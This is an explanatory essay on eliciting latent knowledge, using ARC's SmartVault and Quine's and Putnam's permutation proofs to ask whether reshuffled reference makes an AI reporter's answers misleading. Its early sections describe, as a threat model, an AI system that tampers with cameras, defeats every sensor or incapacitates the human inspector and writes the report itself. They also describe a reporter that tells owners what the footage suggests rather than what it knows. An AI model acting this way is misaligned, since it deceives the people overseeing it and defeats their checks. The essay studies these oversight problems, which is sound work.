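# Do Truth-Preserving Permutations of Reference Matter for an AI Reporter's Answers?

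## The vault, the AI reporter and what its words refer to

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It concerns a model that forecasts the world well but outputs only its forecast, such as what a camera will show. The model may hold much information that never appears in the image. The problem is to train a second system to report this information to people in ordinary language, including the parts they cannot check themselves.

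That second system uses words, which connects ELK to older work on what words refer to. In the twentieth century, the American philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that one can reshuffle the things a language's words stand for without changing which sentences are true. If they were right, training a machine to give correct answers may not settle what its words refer to. Whether that matters to anyone who relies on the answers is a separate and less settled question.

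### The SmartVault

The usual illustration of ELK comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, because many useful sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. An AI system operates them instead. It is built around the predictor, a learned model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge whether the forecast outcomes look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose forecast looks good.

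The weakness is in that last step. A plan that protects the diamond produces footage of a diamond on a pedestal, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a robber has stolen the real one. Nothing in the search favors the first plan over the others. Christiano and colleagues thought extra cameras were sensible but did not want to depend on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that defeat every sensor at once. A human inspector also counts as a sensor here, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself.

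In the tampering case, though, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, because it could not otherwise correctly forecast a camera image that no longer depends on the room. The predictor "knows" about the theft in this loose sense, and the knowledge is latent because the forecast image doesn't show it.

The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, meant to reveal what the predictor has worked out about the vault. It shares all the internal computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An owner with a reliable reporter would not need to understand how the theft worked. If the footage showed a safe-looking diamond but the reporter answered "no", that would be reason enough to reject the plan.

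### Two models of one room

Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, to see how a reporter might arrive at its answers. A Bayes net is a network of variables, called nodes. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node has probabilities for its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. A node may stand for something large, such as whether the diamond is in the room, or something small, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the values of the nodes for the early footage and the actions, computes the probabilities of the rest, and takes its forecast from the nodes for the later footage. The human has a different net and, after watching the footage and seeing the list of actions, infers the values of its other nodes and answers from the relevant ones.

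Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network is this tidy. They wanted a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so a method that fails on a simple predictor doesn't meet their goal.

Beyond the footage and the actions, the two nets need not share any nodes. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In one example, the human has a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every position (x, y, z) in space, and each node's value is whatever is at that position. A reporter can translate by searching the positions for the diamond and setting the human's node to the option that covers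 those coordinates. If the coordinates lie in a bag on its way out of the building, the node takes the value "Inside a robber's pack" and the answer to the owner's question is "no", whatever the camera shows.

A reporter that works like this is a direct translator, which maps the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator instead extracts only the footage (the early part and the forecast of the later part) and the actions, applies the human's style of inference to them, and reports what a person would conclude. When the footage would fool a person, the human simulator answers "yes". Let p be the values of all the predictor's nodes, v the footage and a the actions. The direct translator computes some function f(p), and the human simulator computes g(v, a), which discards everything in p that does not show up on camera.

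Christiano and colleagues also worked out the contrast in a precisely defined setting, John Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells. Their imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and explain what they see in terms of objects, such as a "D", which has size five and moves diagonally. The direct translator has a pattern of cells for each kind of object. To find the probability that a D will be at a certain place and time, it adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories in which the D pattern occurs there and then. The human simulator first converts each history into block counts, then works out what someone observing those counts would believe about Ds.

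In this toy world one can write the translation down. For the general case, Christiano and colleagues could not specify precisely what the translating functions should do, and they had no firm reason to expect that such functions even exist. They thought, intuitively, that each net predicts well because it corresponds to reality in some way, so a correct translation would go from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the human's net. Questions about reference arise because this translation depends on how each net corresponds to the world.

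### What training scores

Developers cannot train the reporter on the cases they care about most, because they do not know the right answers in those cases. The simplest plan is to train it on easier situations, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens. Each training case pairs one of these situations with a question that a person asks about it. The reporter answers, and the person assigns the answer a loss, a number that is zero for a good answer and higher for a bad one. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce the loss.

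Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode calculates the loss from the actions, the footage before and after them, the question and the answer. It does not take the referent of the reporter's word "diamond" as an input. They also suggest a more forgiving rule, under which an answer incurs a loss only if it is unambiguously worse than some alternative answer. Under both rules, the human scores whole answers, such as "Yes, the diamond is on the pedestal", and never scores the referent of "diamond" separately. Two reporters that give the same answers on every training case therefore get the same loss, even if they reach those answers differently. The direct translator and the human simulator can be such a pair.

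### Reference, extension and truth

Reference is the relation between a word or phrase and what it stands for. In the sentence "The diamond is in the vault", "the diamond" refers to a particular stone, its referent. The rest of the sentence, "is in the vault", is a predicate. Its extension is the set of things it is true of, which here contains the stone, the pedestal, the camera and whatever else is inside. The sentence is true exactly when the referent of "the diamond" belongs to the extension of "is in the vault".

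The sentence's truth value is whether it is actually true or false, and its truth conditions are the possible situations in which it would be true. To state those conditions, we need the predicate's extension in each situation, since the contents of the vault vary. If d is the stone and V(w) is the set of things in the vault in situation w, the sentence is true in w if and only if d is a member of V(w).

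Two sentences can have the same truth value but different truth conditions. On an ordinary afternoon, "The diamond is in the vault" and "The camera shows a diamond in the vault" are both true. If a robber takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows one, only the second is still true. A reporter that was asked whether the diamond is in the vault, and said "yes" whenever the second sentence was true, would be right on ordinary afternoons but wrong after the robbery.

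A dictionary, as used here, assigns a referent to every name and an extension to every predicate. Together with the language's grammar, it determines the truth value of every sentence. If it gives extensions for all possible situations, it also determines the truth conditions. But the truth values alone may not determine the dictionary, because more than one dictionary could produce the same truth values.

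### Objects in the world and features inside the predictor

Christiano and colleagues also use the word "dictionary", but in a slightly different sense. They compare the direct translator to a dictionary that maps nodes of the predictor's net to nodes of the human's. They suggest it might tell whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal. Both sides of this dictionary consist of parts of models, so neither includes the diamond itself.

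A dictionary may therefore assign "the diamond" either to the stone itself or to a feature inside the predictor, such as a node or a pattern of activity, that carries information about the stone. In a very simple network, the feature might be a single neuron. A researcher who had found that neuron could read off whether the predictor represents a diamond as being in the room, without training a reporter.

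Whether "The diamond is on the pedestal" is about the stone or about what the predictor's nodes represent matters when the predictor is wrong. Suppose a thief deceives everyone, including the predictor, and its nodes still place the diamond on the pedestal after it has gone. The answer "yes" is then false if the sentence is about the stone, but true if it is about what the nodes represent. In ELK, the questions are about the stone. Christiano and colleagues require a question to be unambiguously about something in the real world, and they treat the internal feature as a sign that the predictor knows the answer. The feature should correlate robustly with the real thing, and that correlation should help to explain why the predictor forecasts well. A direct translator that passes on the predictor's mistake says something false about the stone, but it has not failed at ELK, which aims only to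 stop the system from giving an answer it "knows" to be worse than another.

A feature can also be active at the right moments and still be the wrong one. A network might contain one neuron for the presence of a diamond and another for a human's belief that a diamond is present. The two would usually be active together. Anyone who paired the word "diamond" with the second neuron would get answers that follow human belief, and would notice the mistake only when belief and fact differed.

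Reshuffling also affects the two sorts of dictionary differently. A philosopher can reassign the worldly referents of "diamond" and "vault" without changing what the machine computes or prints. But if an engineer makes the reporter read the 40th node instead of the 38th, the computation changes, and the answers may turn into nonsense unless some other change compensates. Quine's and Putnam's arguments are about how referents are assigned, and they apply to the machine's internals only where the compensation is complete.

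### Whether the answers can still mislead

Quine held two theses about such assignments, which differ in how far rival dictionaries disagree. One, the inscrutability of reference, is that no fact settles which of several dictionaries gives a word's true referent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates it with Quine's invented word "gavagai", which a speaker of an unknown language utters as a rabbit runs past. One translator writes down "rabbit" and another "undetached rabbit-part", and everything the speaker goes on to say and do fits both translations.

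Sentence-level indeterminacy, which Quine called holophrastic, holds that acceptable translations can differ over whole sentences, so that the same sentence may come out true on one translation and false on another. This thesis is stronger than the inscrutability of reference, but less secure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine believed he had a "trivial proof" of inscrutability but came to call the sentence-level thesis a conjecture.

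The owner of the vault wants to know whether to reject a plan, and a correct "yes" or "no" about the diamond seems to be enough to decide. If "diamond" can refer to different things without changing the truth value of any sentence, can the reporter's answer still mislead the owner?

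## How reference can be permuted without changing any truth value

It is a theorem of elementary logic that words can exchange referents while every sentence keeps its truth value. The short proof changes both what the names refer to and what the predicates apply to, so that the two changes cancel out. Few dispute this for simple formal languages, but philosophers disagree about what it shows and how far it extends to a language like English, in which people also talk about what might have happened.

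### Building a second dictionary

The domain is the set of all the objects a language is about. A permutation of the domain is a map p that sends each object in the domain to an object in the domain, so that exactly one object is sent to each. Applying p to the ordinary dictionary gives a new one. If a name refers to a in the ordinary dictionary, it refers to p(a) in the new one. A predicate applies to p(a) in the new dictionary exactly when it applies to a in the ordinary one. Predicates that relate two things follow the same pattern, so "is in" now applies to the pair (p(a), p(b)) exactly when it used to apply to (a, b). Words such as "and", "not" and "every" keep their meanings.

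Suppose the domain contains only a diamond, a vault, an egg and a robber's bag. Let the permutation p map the diamond to the egg, the egg to the vault, the vault to the diamond, and the bag to itself. The diamond is in the vault before the theft and in the bag after it. At both times, nothing else is in anything.

| | Ordinary dictionary | Permuted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" refers to | the diamond | the egg |
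| "the vault" refers to | the vault | the diamond |
| "the egg" refers to | the egg | the vault |
| "the bag" refers to | the bag | the bag |
| "is in" applies, before the theft, to | (diamond, vault) | (egg, diamond) |
| "is in" applies, after the theft, to | (diamond, bag) | (egg, bag) |
| "The diamond is in the vault", before | true | true |
| "The diamond is in the vault", after | false | false |

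On the permuted dictionary, "The diamond is in the vault" is true if "is in" applies to the egg and the diamond, in that order. Before the theft it does, because the diamond is in the vault and p maps the diamond to the egg and the vault to the diamond. After the theft, "is in" applies only to the pair (egg, bag), so the sentence is false and "The diamond is in the bag" is true. Both sentences have the same truth values on the ordinary dictionary.

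On the permuted dictionary, "is in" stands for a different relation, which the egg has to the diamond whenever the diamond is in the vault. This doesn't mean the egg is inside the diamond, and the egg may sit on a kitchen table throughout. When the robber moves the diamond into the bag, the egg loses this relation to the diamond and gains it to the bag, just as a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child in another country.

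### The proof

On the ordinary dictionary, a name c refers to |c| and a predicate P has the extension |P|. The simplest sentences join a predicate P to names c₁, …, cₙ. On the permuted dictionary, such a sentence is true if and only if the sequence (p(|c₁|), …, p(|cₙ|)) belongs to the new extension of P. By construction, this holds if and only if (|c₁|, …, |cₙ|) belongs to |P|, which is the condition for the sentence to be true on the ordinary dictionary.

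This step depends on p being one-to-one. If the diamond is in the vault and the egg is not, but p sends both to the egg, then the new extension of "is in" contains the pair of p(diamond) and p(vault). Since p(diamond) and p(egg) are both the egg, that pair also makes "The egg is in the vault" true when it should be false.

For longer sentences, the proof is by induction. We assume that the two dictionaries give the same truth value to every shorter sentence, and show that they give the same value to the next. "Not" reverses a truth value, and "A and B" is true when both its parts are, so if the parts have the same truth values under both dictionaries, the whole sentence does too. The same reasoning applies to "or" and "if".

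"Something is in the vault" needs more care because it contains no shorter sentence, only "x is in the vault", which has a truth value once x stands for an object. The induction therefore has to prove the slightly stronger claim that a formula is true on the ordinary dictionary with x standing for a if and only if it is true on the permuted dictionary with x standing for p(a). For the simplest formulas, the argument about names also works for variables.

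Suppose "Something is F" is true on the ordinary dictionary. Then some object a makes "x is F" true on that dictionary, so p(a) makes it true on the permuted dictionary, and "Something is F" is true there too. Conversely, if some object b makes "x is F" true on the permuted dictionary, then b is p(a) for some a, because p leaves no object out, and a makes "x is F" true on the ordinary dictionary. "Everything is F" needs no separate step because it amounts to "It is not the case that something is not F". In the example, the diamond makes "Something is in the vault" true on one dictionary and the egg makes it true on the other.

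Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, gives a more general form of the proof, which assigns values to the logical words and lets the permutation act on those too. The permutation leaves the values of "not", "and", "some" and "every" unchanged. Williams mentions a proposal by the logician Alfred Tarski that this invariance is what makes a word logical. The identity predicate "is the same thing as" also keeps its extension under every permutation, because p(a) and p(b) are the same object exactly when a and b are.

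### Quine's proxy functions

The German logician Gottlob Frege used a permutation argument in 1893, but only to show that one of his axioms did not settle what certain terms for abstract objects referred to. Quine applied the idea to all terms in *Ontological Relativity* (1968) and later works, including *Pursuit of Truth* (1990). His version uses a proxy function, which assigns each object its own stand-in, possibly from outside the original domain. In a theory about physical objects, for instance, each object's stand-in can be the region of space and time it fills over its whole existence. "Fido" then names the region that a certain dog fills from birth to death, and "is a dog" applies to the regions that dogs fill, so "Fido is a dog" is still true. The proof's only adjustment is that "everything" and "something" now range over the stand-ins.

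Quine went further and suggested replacing each region with a set of number quadruples, its coordinates in a chosen frame. A purely mathematical object could then take the place of a chipmunk without any conflict with the evidence.

Quine needed two premises besides the logic to conclude that reference is inscrutable. He held that people learn language by connecting whole sentences with sensory stimulation, and that any difference in meaning must show up in publicly observable behavior. Nobody can point at a dog without also pointing at the region it fills. Whatever prompts a speaker to agree to "This is a dog" would equally support "This is the region of a dog", so behavior does not decide between the two readings. In *Things and Their Place in Theories* (1981), Quine wrote that objects serve "merely as indices along the way" and that we may replace them as we please if we preserve the connections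 between sentences. On this view, asking what "Fido" refers to means asking how to translate it into some other language, whose own terms can be reinterpreted in the same way.

Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, calls inscrutability moderate when the candidate referents are closely related, like a dog and the region it occupies, or Quine's rabbits and undetached rabbit-parts. On the extreme version, no fact settles whether "London" refers to London or Sydney. Permutations lead to the extreme version because p can be any reshuffling of objects. De Rizzo (2020), in *The Indeterminacy of the Distinction between Objects and Ways of Being*, goes further, adapting the argument to suggest that the truth conditions of sentences don't even settle what counts as an object and what counts as a way for an object to be.

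Williams separates two premises in all such arguments. The first is that several dictionaries get every whole sentence right, which is a matter for mathematical proof. The second is that getting whole sentences right is the only test of a dictionary. Quine, Putnam and the American philosopher Donald Davidson each accepted some form of the second, but anyone who thinks that causal links or natural kinds help to fix reference rejects it.

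### Putnam's cats and cherries

Two dictionaries that agree on what is actually true might still disagree about what would be true in other circumstances, and a speaker could then tell them apart by asking about those circumstances. Putnam wanted dictionaries that could not be told apart this way, and in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he illustrated his construction with the sentence "A cat is on a mat".

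The method is to reinterpret "cat" and "mat", as "cat\*" and "mat\*", differently in different possible worlds. Abbott and Hauser (1995) go through the cases in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*. In worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees, so "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true because a cherry is on a tree. In worlds where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their ordinary extensions, so the sentence is true because a cat is on a mat. In all other worlds, "mat\*" applies to quarks, and the sentence is false because nothing sits on a quark. The starred sentence is therefore true in exactly the worlds where "A cat is on a mat" is true. The actual world belongs to the first group, so "cat\*" applies to cherries here.

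The example preserves the truth value of only one sentence. If "tree" kept its usual meaning, "A cat is on a tree" would mean that a cherry is on a tree, and might change from false to true. The theorem in the appendix to Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) therefore covers all the predicates of a language together. Putnam lists the possible worlds as W₁, W₂ and so on, and for each world Wⱼ chooses a permutation Pⱼ of the individuals in that world. Each predicate now applies in Wⱼ to the Pⱼ-images of the things it used to apply to in Wⱼ. The proof already given shows that no truth value changes in any world. Each sentence is therefore true in the same worlds as before, so its truth conditions are also unchanged.

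The situations before and after the theft can serve as two such worlds. The four-object example used p for both, but Putnam's method allows a second map, q, after the theft. If q swaps the diamond with the bag and leaves the vault and the egg unchanged, "the diamond" refers to the egg before the theft and to the bag after it. After the theft, "is in" applies only to the pair (bag, diamond). "The diamond is in the bag" is therefore true and "The diamond is in the vault" is false, as under the ordinary interpretation.

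Putnam also claimed that his second dictionary can always differ from the first, as long as some predicate in some world applies to some things but not to all. He was right about predicates of single objects, because swapping an object inside the extension with one outside it changes the extension. But the claim fails for some relations. Barr's *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's* reports a counterexample by Ed Keenan, the identity relation on a set of two objects. Identity holds of some pairs and not of others, yet no permutation alters it. Barr proves that ordinary sentences can fix the identity relation on any finite domain by requiring enough objects to be distinct, even in a language with no built-in identity sign.

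According to Barr, Putnam's claim is true on infinite domains, but his proof is inadequate. Barr's replacement proof sorts the objects into infinitely many groups, each with infinitely many members, and reads "is the same thing as" as "is in the same group as". If the language has no separate identity sign, this substitution doesn't change the truth value of any sentence of elementary logic. The flaw does little damage to Putnam's argument in any case, because unlike identity, most predicates people use, including "is a diamond" and "is in", change their extensions under some permutations.

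### Adverbs, possibilities and "I"

English contains much more than names, predicates and quantifiers. A guard can say "The robber ran quickly", "The diamond might have been lost" or "I was here yesterday". To cover such sentences, Williams proved the theorem again in the philosopher David Lewis's general semantics, a 1970 framework of the kind many linguists use for natural languages.

Williams uses two basic categories, names and sentences, and leaves out Lewis's third, common nouns, for simplicity. The framework classifies every other expression by what it combines with and what the combination produces. "Runs" combines with a name to make a sentence, and "fast" combines with "runs" to make "runs fast", which also needs a name to make a sentence. An expression's category determines what kind of intension, or meaning, it has. A sentence's intension is a function that gives its truth value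 at each index, where an index consists of a possible world, a time, a place and other circumstances. A name's intension is a function that gives an object at each index. Any other expression's intension is a function from the intensions of the expressions it combines with to the intensions of the results.

Williams then defines a permuted version r′ of every intension r. If r is the intension of a sentence, r′ is the same as r. If a name picks out an object a at some index, its permuted version picks out p(a) there. If a function f takes r to s, then f′ takes r′ to s′. Suppose "runs" has the intension f and "Susan" has the intension r, so that "Susan runs" has the intension f(r). On the permuted dictionary, the sentence has the intension f′(r′), which by definition equals (f(r))′. Since f(r) is the intension of a sentence, permuting it changes nothing, so f′(r′) equals f(r). The same reasoning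 works at every level of grammar. However many adverbs and modal words a sentence contains, it keeps its intension and therefore its truth conditions.

The theorem also holds for languages with words like "I" and "here", whose referents depend on who is speaking and where. Williams points out that the permutation can even differ from context to context. "London" might refer to London when someone writes it and to Paris when someone else reads it, and no sentence would change its truth conditions in any context. In his view this counts heavily against extreme inscrutability. The inference "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female" is good only if the names keep their referents throughout. If no fact settles whether they do, no fact settles whether any argument is good. This objection challenges the philosophical conclusion but relies on the theorem, because Williams builds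 the shifting assignments of reference by splicing permuted ones together.

Williams accepts that his proof does not apply to meanings as fine-grained as structured propositions. Some philosophers think that a sentence expresses such a proposition, which contains the objects its words refer to. On that view, "The diamond is in the vault" expresses a different proposition once "the diamond" refers to the egg, even though the two propositions are true in the same worlds. Williams thinks the problem then reappears as the question of what makes a sentence express one structured proposition rather than another.

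### Names for things that do not exist

In *Inscrutability and its Discontents* (2005), Vann McGee argues that Peter Unger's "problem of the many" supports inscrutability as well as Quine's arguments do. As Williams explains the problem, no fact settles exactly which lump of rock "Kilimanjaro" names, though every candidate is mountain-like and in the right area. McGee objects only to the wild permutations, which he thinks fail once a language can express possibility.

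Suppose there is a possible world where the diamond exists but the egg doesn't. If the same permutation applies in every world, "the diamond" refers to the egg even in that world, where there is no such egg. If each world has its own permutation, limited to the things that exist in it, "the diamond" has to refer to something else in that world, perhaps the bag. Treated as a name, it then refers to different things in different worlds. Most philosophers believe that proper names are rigid, meaning that a name refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything. A defender of permutations apparently has to give up rigidity or accept that a name can refer to something in a world where that thing doesn't exist.

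Williams thinks that a defender of the permutation argument can accept either side of the dilemma. People already refer to Beethoven, who no longer exists, and the philosopher Nathan Salmon has argued that we can name the merely possible person who would have developed from a particular sperm and egg if they had met. Beethoven has left causal traces and a merely possible person has not, but this difference matters only if reference requires causal contact, which anyone who accepts the permutation argument has already denied. Some philosophers also deny that different things exist in different worlds, and if they are right, the dilemma does not arise.

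The evidence for rigidity comes from the truth conditions of sentences such as "Aristotle could have died at birth". The permuted dictionary leaves the truth conditions of all these sentences unchanged, so this evidence cannot count against the permuted dictionary.

McGee also has a technical objection about variables. On the usual rules, a variable keeps its object as it moves from one possible world to another. In the theft example, map p is for the situation before the theft and map q is for the situation after it. Before the theft, "Something in the vault might have been in the bag" is true on the ordinary dictionary, because the diamond is in the vault and could have been in the bag. On the permuted dictionary, the object that satisfies "x is in the vault" is the egg. In the situation after the theft, "is in" applies only to the bag and the diamond, so the egg does not satisfy "x is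 in the bag" and the sentence becomes false.

Williams answers that the defender can permute the variables too. If x stands for the diamond throughout, and each world's own map is applied whenever x is evaluated there, then x picks out the egg before the theft and the bag after it, and the sentence is true again. Using the single map p in both situations would also avoid the problem. The usual rule for variables is convenient, but Williams sees no reason why a permuted dictionary must follow it. That seems right if sentences are the only test, but the permutation then has to change the rules of the language as well as its vocabulary.

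### Does the argument prove only ambiguity?

Another objection, which starts from a puzzle of Frege's, is that Quine's conclusion does not follow from his argument. Suppose someone explains the word "direction" only by the rule that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. This rule leaves open what sort of object a direction is, and does not even rule out that the direction of the Earth's axis is Julius Caesar. Frege concluded that the explanation was defective, because "the direction of the Earth's axis" is supposed to pick out exactly one object.

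A critic of Quine draws the same lesson about "Fido". If being Fido is just being the thing that speakers point at when they truly say "This is Fido", then both the dog and its region qualify. "Fido" would then be ambiguous, like "the book written by Kant", since Kant wrote several. For Frege, sentences containing such a phrase are neither true nor false. On Russell's analysis, which Quine adopted, they are false, because "The F is G" means that exactly one thing is F and that it is G. Almost nothing we say would then be true. The critic takes this to refute Quine's premise that verbal behavior alone determines reference.

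We can check the charge against the vault example. Russell's analysis turns "The diamond is in the vault" into "Exactly one thing is a diamond, and it is in the vault". This sentence contains only predicates, quantifiers and identity, so the theorem covers it. "Is a diamond" applies to exactly one thing on each dictionary, the diamond on the ordinary one and the egg on the permuted one. Before the theft, the sentence is true on both dictionaries.

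There are two candidates only if we merge the dictionaries, so that "is a diamond" applies to both the diamond and the egg. But the merged dictionary fails the test that the two separate dictionaries pass, because it makes "There is exactly one diamond" false, and speakers accept that sentence.

Quine replaced a name such as "Pegasus" with a predicate, "pegasizes", that he did not analyze further. A matching predicate for Fido would apply to one dog on the ordinary dictionary and to one region on the other. Quine's treatment of names therefore does not require "Fido" to mean "the thing speakers point at when they say 'This is Fido'", though the critic might insist on that meaning.

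The critic is right that the theorem alone does not make all the dictionaries equally correct. Quine also needs his view that a dictionary has only behavior to fit, and a reader who finds the conclusion absurd can reject that view and keep the theorem. But accepting the view would not make our ordinary statements untrue. Philosophers who write about vague words often count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the words precise. The same policy works here, because the permuted dictionaries all give each sentence the same truth value. For example, "The diamond is in the vault" is true on all of them before the theft and false on all of them afterwards.

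## Whether unchanged truth values make the permutations harmless

If every permuted dictionary makes "The diamond is in the vault" true in the same situations, the owner of the vault seems to lose nothing by not knowing which dictionary the reporter uses. The reasoning has three premises:

1. The reporter outputs whole sentences, or a "yes" or "no" that stands for a whole sentence.
2. Each sentence is true in the same possible situations on the permuted dictionary as on the ordinary one.
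3. The owner relies only on whether the sentences are true.

It follows that nothing the owner relies on changes when a permuted dictionary replaces the ordinary one.

Premise 2 is the permutation theorem. The other two premises describe how people use a reporter, so they may hold only for some uses. The conclusion also only compares two dictionaries and doesn't establish whether the answers are good. A human simulator wrongly answers "yes" when tampered footage shows a diamond, whether or not its dictionary is permuted.

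### Two reporters with the same answers

A philosopher can assign a permuted dictionary to a reporter without changing the reporter itself, so its answers obviously stay the same. The effect of a permutation is less obvious when the dictionary is built into the reporter, which uses it to work out its answers.

Let s be the predictor's state and p the permutation. Reporter A has a fixed set of labels, one for each object that people might ask about, and a table that gives the label |c| for each name c. For each predicate P, it uses s to work out a list P(s) of the labels to which P applies. To answer "Is c P?", A looks up |c| and checks whether |c| is on the list P(s). Reporter B works the same way, except that its table and lists contain p(a) wherever A's contain the label a.

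A answers "yes" exactly when |c| is on the list P(s). B answers "yes" exactly when p(|c|) is on its own list, which contains p(a) for every a in P(s). Because p never sends two labels to the same label, p(|c|) is on B's list only if |c| is on A's. The two conditions therefore coincide, and for every state s and every question Q,

A(s, Q) = B(s, Q).

Predicates that relate two things work the same way, except that their lists contain pairs of labels. Before the theft in the four-object example, A finds (diamond, vault) on its list for "is in", B finds (egg, diamond) on its list, and both answer "yes".

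A and B get the same loss on every training case, and would on any case developers added later. An engineer could tell them apart by inspecting their internals, but not by testing their answers.

The old and new dictionaries also agree on truth values in new situations, because the equation covers every state of the predictor, including states that arise only when a robber uses a method nobody has thought of. In *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, Nimtz (2005) explains why a permutation argument needs this generality. People agree to "It's raining" at some times and not at others, so an interpretation that gives the sentence one fixed truth value is not even a candidate. Putnam's permutations meet this demand because he defines them world by world, which preserves truth values even in situations that have never occurred. They do not reinterpret "The diamond is in the vault" as "The camera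 shows a diamond in the vault", because the two sentences have different truth conditions.

Nimtz thinks that most permuted dictionaries are incorrect even if, as Quine and Davidson hold, only verbal behavior determines reference. A speaker who says "It's raining" stops saying so when the rain stops, but no change in the surroundings makes the speaker give up "Tigers are carnivores". Behavior therefore links some utterances to the speaker's situation, and often to one part of it, such as the patch of ground where a tiger is. Nimtz argues that a dictionary on which all words refer to numbers would break these links, and that the only acceptable stand-ins would be things in the same place as the original object, such as its surface. He also argues that a word like "tiger" should apply to things of one kind in every situation, which rules out Putnam's reinterpretation, where cats and cherries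 are exchanged only in some situations.

A follower of Quine could reply that the link between "It's raining" and the rain is just that speakers agree to the sentence when it rains, and that the permuted dictionary preserves this link exactly. The harmlessness argument does not depend on who is right, because even if Nimtz is right and fewer dictionaries are correct, the incorrect ones still give every answer the same truth conditions.

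### Davidson's view of reference

Davidson accepted an extreme form of the inscrutability of reference, on which no fact settles what any name refers to. He thought little was lost because of the role he gave reference. *Davidson on reference* (Williams 2012) reconstructs his position from the question of how people with finite minds can learn to understand indefinitely many sentences. Davidson's answer is that someone could use a short list of axioms to work out when each sentence is true. For example, they could work out that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs.

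Reference reduces the number of axioms a learner needs. Suppose a language has ten names, ten predicates, "not" and "and". If each of the hundred simplest sentences has its own axiom, the learner needs 102 axioms, including one each for "not" and "and". If the axioms instead give a referent for each name and a condition for each predicate, 22 are enough. Davidson held that the function of reference is "exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences".

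In Davidson's account, an interpreter first finds out when speakers hold each sentence true and then looks for axioms that fit. The ordinary axioms fit, but so do permuted ones, and Davidson concluded that no further fact makes one set the right one.

This conclusion assumes that getting whole sentences right is the only test of a dictionary, an assumption Williams calls "sentential constraints." It is a natural assumption because people tell each other how things are in whole sentences. A loss that scores only whole answers also tests a reporter at the level of whole sentences.

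Sentential constraints are about what makes a dictionary correct. The harmlessness argument needs a weaker assumption, premise 3, which is only about what the owner relies on. Someone who believes that causal contact with diamonds fixes the referent of "diamond" will say that reporter B has the wrong dictionary, but can still accept B's answers, since they are true whenever A's are.

Reference may explain things only by helping to determine truth conditions. When Ada's friend hears "Ada runs" and comes to believe that Ada runs, the sentence's truth conditions help to explain the belief, and the referent of "Ada" contributes only by helping to determine those conditions. Williams calls this a bottleneck, and suggests that if reference explains things only in this way, what we think about reference is a "don't care" issue for the rest of our theory of the world. Davidson compared reference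 with the unobservable particles of physics, but Williams doubts the comparison. Physicists who posited atoms to explain heat could also use them to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, but it isn't clear that reference has any similar second use.

You can accept the bottleneck without agreeing with Davidson that reference is inscrutable. In 1975, the American philosopher Hartry Field argued that reference is a definite relation, which he identified with certain causal relations. But he also argued that our interest in that relation is a convention, like driving on the right, and that a permuted relation would explain everything just as well.

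There may be exceptions. Suppose someone describes the seating at a meeting by pointing at chairs in turn and saying "the boss", "Ada" and so on. The listeners learn who sits where, though the speaker has not pronounced a full sentence. If these fragments are just names, as the philosopher Robert Stainton argues, then reference helps explain what the listeners learn without the help of a sentence's truth conditions. Other philosophers and linguists think the speaker has uttered a sentence, such as "Ada sits here", but left part of it unpronounced.

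A reporter that answers "What is in the bag?" with "the diamond" also outputs a fragment, but the question supplies the missing words. The owner can rely on the answer as "The diamond is in the bag", which the theorem covers. An arrow labeled "diamond" on a floor plan is more like the seating case. We can read it as "The diamond is here", if the permutation moves the referent of "here" along with the others. Premise 1 therefore allows many outputs that don't look like sentences, as long as some sentence expresses what the owner takes from them.

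### Speaking one's own language

The permutation argument might also seem to apply to the owner's own words. If no fact settles what the owner means by "diamond", the original question may not have been about a diamond.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) answers Putnam's related argument that a theory that passes every test we can set cannot be false, because some assignment of referents will make it true. Van Fraassen replies that we cannot pick out an assignment of words to things in the world unless we can describe those things, and if we can describe them, we can also say which assignments are wrong. An assignment on which "cat" does not apply to cats is wrong, and a theory that is true only on wrong assignments is false.

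Van Fraassen calls "'Cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. It is not a necessary truth, since English might have developed so that "cat" denoted gnats, but someone who uses "cat" as a word of their own language cannot coherently deny it. A Dutch speaker learning English can wonder whether "cat" is a word for *katten* and has to find out by observation, while an English speaker who asks whether "cat" is a word for cats has nothing to investigate. On a related view, reference is indeterminate for a theorist who describes a language from outside, but this does not affect people who use the language to talk about ordinary things.

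In *The Hole Argument and Putnam's Paradox*, Cheng and Read (2026) defend van Fraassen against a possible reply. A critic might treat English as a foreign language and invent a new language to describe how English words match up with things. Cheng and Read answer that the same doubt applies to the new language, so the critic needs another language to describe that one, and so on. They think this regress defeats the critic because people have a limited ability to construct languages and theories.

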